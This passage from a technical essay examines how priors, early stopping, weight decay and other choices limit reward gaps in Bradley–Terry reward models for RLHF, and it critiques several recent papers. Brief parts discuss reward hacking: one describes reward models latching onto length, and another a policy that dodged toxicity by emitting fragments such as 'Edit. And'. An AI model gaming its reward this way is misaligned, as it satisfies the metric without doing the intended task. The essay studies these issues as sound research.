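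We can't tell from a single label for i over k whether the true figure is 98.01% or 99.99%. The prior or the details of training then determine whether the chatbot learns to prefer i to j.

Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that if the probabilities of i beating k and of k beating j are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a small change in the first changes the probability of i beating j by more than ten times as much in only 0.3% of cases. But this assumes that strong preferences are rare. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same very wide prior, i is closer to j than to k half the time, and the ratio of the two changes is then usually enormous. As the prior widens, the share of cases in which the ratio exceeds ten, or any other threshold, therefore tends to one half.

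### What keeps the gap finite in practice

The simplest limit is that developers stop training. Take a single free gap that starts at zero, and let t be the learning rate times the number of training steps. If the steps are small and we average the loss over the record, a unanimous record gives

θ + exp(θ) = 1 + t,

so after long training the gap is close to ln t. The table applies this to the cyclist's two records. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the zero-centred normal prior that would make the same θ the most probable value after the 10–0 record.

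| Training length t | Gap, 9–1 | Gap, 10–0 | Matching normal prior, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 13.8 | 1,200 |

Early stopping thus acts approximately like a prior whose width grows with the length of training. At t = 10, the matching prior gives 1.56 for the 9–1 record, while early stopping gives 1.64. Early stopping also produces one estimate instead of a distribution, so it gives no evidence for comparing models.

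Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a reward network reaches the lowest possible loss. They prove that the network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the data grow if its loss is close enough to the minimum. Their usual measure of error can be infinite when a network is confidently wrong, so they cap it at a constant B. The guarantee weakens in proportion to B, so this theory also needs a cut-off.

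Stopping early can make the result depend on chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward networks with the same data and settings, which gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the differences to small datasets, random variation in training and the small number of passes through the data. Some of the differences may be harmless, because preferences don't determine where zero lies on each network's scale.

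Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, is closer to an explicit prior. For a linear layer on fixed features, minimizing the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights gives the most probable weights under a normal prior with standard deviation s = 1/√(Nλ), where N is the number of labelled pairs. With λ = 0.01, the cyclist's 10–0 record gives a gap of 3.4, and the implied s is 3.2. A 1,000–0 record gives the same gap because its average loss is the same, but the implied s is 0.32. A developer who keeps λ fixed while collecting more data therefore makes the prior narrower. In a deep network the correspondence is looser, because many layers of weights combine to produce each reward.

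Label smoothing also limits the gap by treating a small share of each label as if it had gone the other way. With 10% smoothing, the 10–0 record has the same best-fitting gap as the 9–1 record has without smoothing.

Reward centring fixes only the additive constant, which preferences do not determine, and does not limit the difference between two scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to sum to zero. Another method penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which amounts to a normal prior on the sum and a flat prior on the difference. Scores of 500 and −500 satisfy the first method's constraint and incur no penalty under the second, so something else has to limit the scale.

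*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale of its reward weights with a symmetric Dirichlet prior and adds a separate temperature, which also needs a limit.

### Explicit priors on rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to infer what a language model has learned to value. An ordinary model and a version trained with RLHF to avoid toxic language continue the same prompts, and the method treats the RLHF model's continuation as preferred. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. The Bradley–Terry likelihood has a fixed inverse temperature.

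They approximate the posterior with a normal distribution, which they fit by maximising the evidence lower bound. This bound is the average log likelihood under the fitted distribution, minus that distribution's KL divergence from the prior. It never exceeds the log evidence. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues centre the prior on zero so that no feature starts out more important than another. They give no reason for its width, σ₀, and they compare results across tasks, language-model sizes and numbers of rounds, but not across values of σ₀. The width could matter a great deal. Suppose the features are the 2,048 numbers in a hidden layer of Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models they test, each scaled to a variance of 1. The gap in reward between two unrelated texts then has a prior standard deviation of about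 64σ₀. With σ₀ = 1 and β = 1, the prior implies that in 94% of comparisons, one text is more than 99% certain to be preferred. For the gap to have a standard deviation of 3, σ₀ would have to be about 0.05.

The inferred reward ranks 75% of pairs correctly with Llama-3.2-1B and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, judging helpfulness, the figures are 72.5% and 72.9%. If the linear reward does no better on its training pairs, those pairs are not separable, and the data themselves limit the reward gap between answers.

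The paper reports a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.053 for the smaller model's comparisons. That score and the 25% error rate can't describe the same predictions. Each wrongly ranked pair contributes a squared error of at least 0.25, so ranking 25% of pairs wrongly gives a score of at least 0.062.

The paper measures progress by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which falls as the posterior narrows. It falls from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five, while accuracy stays almost the same. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same final posterior however the data were split into rounds, so the drop must come from using more data or from fitting the approximation for longer. The measure also depends on σ₀. With 2,048 weights, doubling σ₀ would raise the prior's log-determinant by about 2,800.

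The most useful experiment was to train a language model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote normal sentences and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. This is evidence that the inferred rewards can work as a training signal, but it provides little evidence about the prior.

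Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the prior on the probability of preferring an answer. Their network reads a few example preferences before it judges a new pair of answers, then outputs a Beta distribution for the probability z that the first answer is better. One output, θ, sets the distribution's mean, σ(θ), and a second sets how narrow it is. The prior on z is uniform from 0 to 1, so the reward gap between the answers, which is the log-odds of z, has a standard logistic prior. That is a reasonable scale for many everyday choices.

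The training loss is the average of −ln z plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the prior. The multiple is λ/N, where N is the number of demonstrations and λ is a constant. Hong and colleagues prove that for each labelled pair this loss has exactly one minimum, at a finite gap. With the uniform prior, their formula for it becomes

θ = ln(1 + N/λ).

The proof combines the two terms of the loss into one KL divergence from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + N/λ and 1. This is the posterior from a uniform prior after N/λ unanimous choices. With one demonstration and λ = 0.1, the network's target for a single label is the same as the posterior after the cyclist's 10–0 record, which has a mean of 11/12. The table gives the target gap for the values of λ they tried.

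| λ | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Only N/λ = 1 corresponds to ordinary Bayesian updating on one label. The other settings count the label several times, up to 160 times in the table, although according to the paper, demonstrations are not repeated observations of the new pair. The target is the same for every pair with equally many demonstrations, as in the squared loss of Azar and colleagues. A network flexible enough to reach every target would give such pairs the same gap, whether the preference is slight or overwhelming. The theorem guarantees that the gap is finite, but λ determines its size.

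Hong and colleagues say they use a uniform prior because there is no data for a more informative one, and suggest that votes from several models could supply such data. They do not try other priors, but they do vary λ, and choose 0.1 because it gives the best calibration.

An experiment without the KL term shows that the pull towards the prior matters. The demonstrations were a mix of normal and reversed preferences, and the test was whether the network followed the reversed preference in the same proportion. With 32 demonstrations, the average discrepancy was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 when the term had a fixed weight and 0.10 when its weight was λ/N. A Bradley–Terry network that read the same demonstrations had a discrepancy of 0.26.

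The gains in accuracy are less clear. On RM-Bench, a test of reward networks, the method's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry network scored 70.2% without any. A small model trained in mathematics with the method's rewards solved 53.8% of test problems with λ = 0.1 and 50.2% with λ = 0.5, compared with 51.4% for one trained with the ordinary network's rewards. The 3.6-point difference between the two λ settings was larger than the method's 2.4-point lead at λ = 0.1.

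*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses priors to stop the reward model from relying on superficial features such as length. Each answer gets 1,024 non-negative factors, and its reward is their weighted sum, with non-negative weights shared by all answers. Every factor and weight has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1. A neural network approximates the posteriors with Weibull distributions, chosen for convenience.

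Non-negative rewards have a natural zero, but the gap between two of them is still unbounded. Under these priors, each factor contributes a variance of 4 to the gap between two answers, so the gap has a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64. About 94% of comparisons are therefore more than 99% certain in advance, as in our example with σ₀ = 1. Duan and colleagues choose Gamma priors because they are standard for this kind of factor model and encourage most factors to be near zero. They do not justify the scale by what it implies about choices, or test other scales.

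They vary η, which multiplies the KL terms in the loss, and choose 10⁻⁵ because it gives the best average accuracy on their benchmarks. For 40,000 pairs, a true evidence bound divided by the number of pairs would multiply the shared weights' KL term by 1/40,000 (2.5 × 10⁻⁵) and the KL terms for the answers' factors by 1. The chosen η is therefore roughly right for the weights but about 100,000 times too small for the factors, so the factors' prior has little influence on training.

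With 40,000 training pairs and a small base model, accuracy rose from 68.8% for the ordinary network to 74.2% on held-out pairs, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. On pairs in which the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These substantial improvements may come more from the non-negative factors than from the priors, since RewardBench accuracy was still 72.7% with η reduced to 10⁻⁶.

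Duan and colleagues also trained two chatbots with these rewards and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that the average score rose by 12.2 points for one chatbot and 6.6 for the other. Averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points, and most of the first chatbot's gain comes from two benchmarks. For the second chatbot, four of the five rival methods have a slightly higher average. The results were more encouraging when two human experts compared answers blind. The first chatbot won 51% of 50 comparisons against its original version and lost 31%.

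### Accuracy in place of evidence

All three projects compare reward networks by accuracy on held-out pairs, by calibration, or by the behaviour of a model trained on the rewards. None compares them by Bayesian evidence, and no published work appears to compute the evidence or a Bayes factor for reward networks of this kind.

We can't tell from accuracy whether the prior has the right scale, because multiplying every gap by ten doesn't change how the network ranks any pair. Sun and colleagues argue that ranking is all we need when we use the network to pick the best of several answers. In RLHF the size of the gap matters too. Developers can offset a tenfold increase in all gaps by making τ ten times larger, but they can't use τ to correct gaps that are too large for some pairs and too small for others.

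Calibration depends on the scale of the rewards. A network that is 99.9% sure of every preference and right 75% of the time is badly calibrated. But a calibration test evaluates the fitted network, so it can fail to reveal a bad prior if the data or early stopping have kept the reward gaps reasonable.

Bou and colleagues come closest to computing the evidence, since they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm. Comparing feature sets by that bound would be subject to Bartlett's paradox, with thousands of parameters. If the data determine all 2,048 weights well, doubling σ₀ divides the evidence by about 2²⁰⁴⁸. To make the same comparison with Hong and colleagues' objective, we would also have to set N/λ to 1, and with Duan and colleagues' objective we would have to restore the full KL terms.

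The usual way of collecting labels also limits what the evidence can show. If every answer has its own reward and annotators compare each answer only once, any prior that treats the two answers in a pair alike gives each label a probability of one half. The evidence for N labels is then 1/2ᴺ whatever the prior's width, the same as if annotators tossed coins. Features shared between answers can make the evidence informative, because one label then helps to predict another.

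Repeated labels help us estimate the scale even without shared features. If ten annotators with the same preferences judge each of 1,000 pairs, the number of unanimous results provides a good deal of information about the scale, as it did for the 20 commuters. Labeling 10,000 pairs once each costs about as much but, without shared features, provides no information about the scale.
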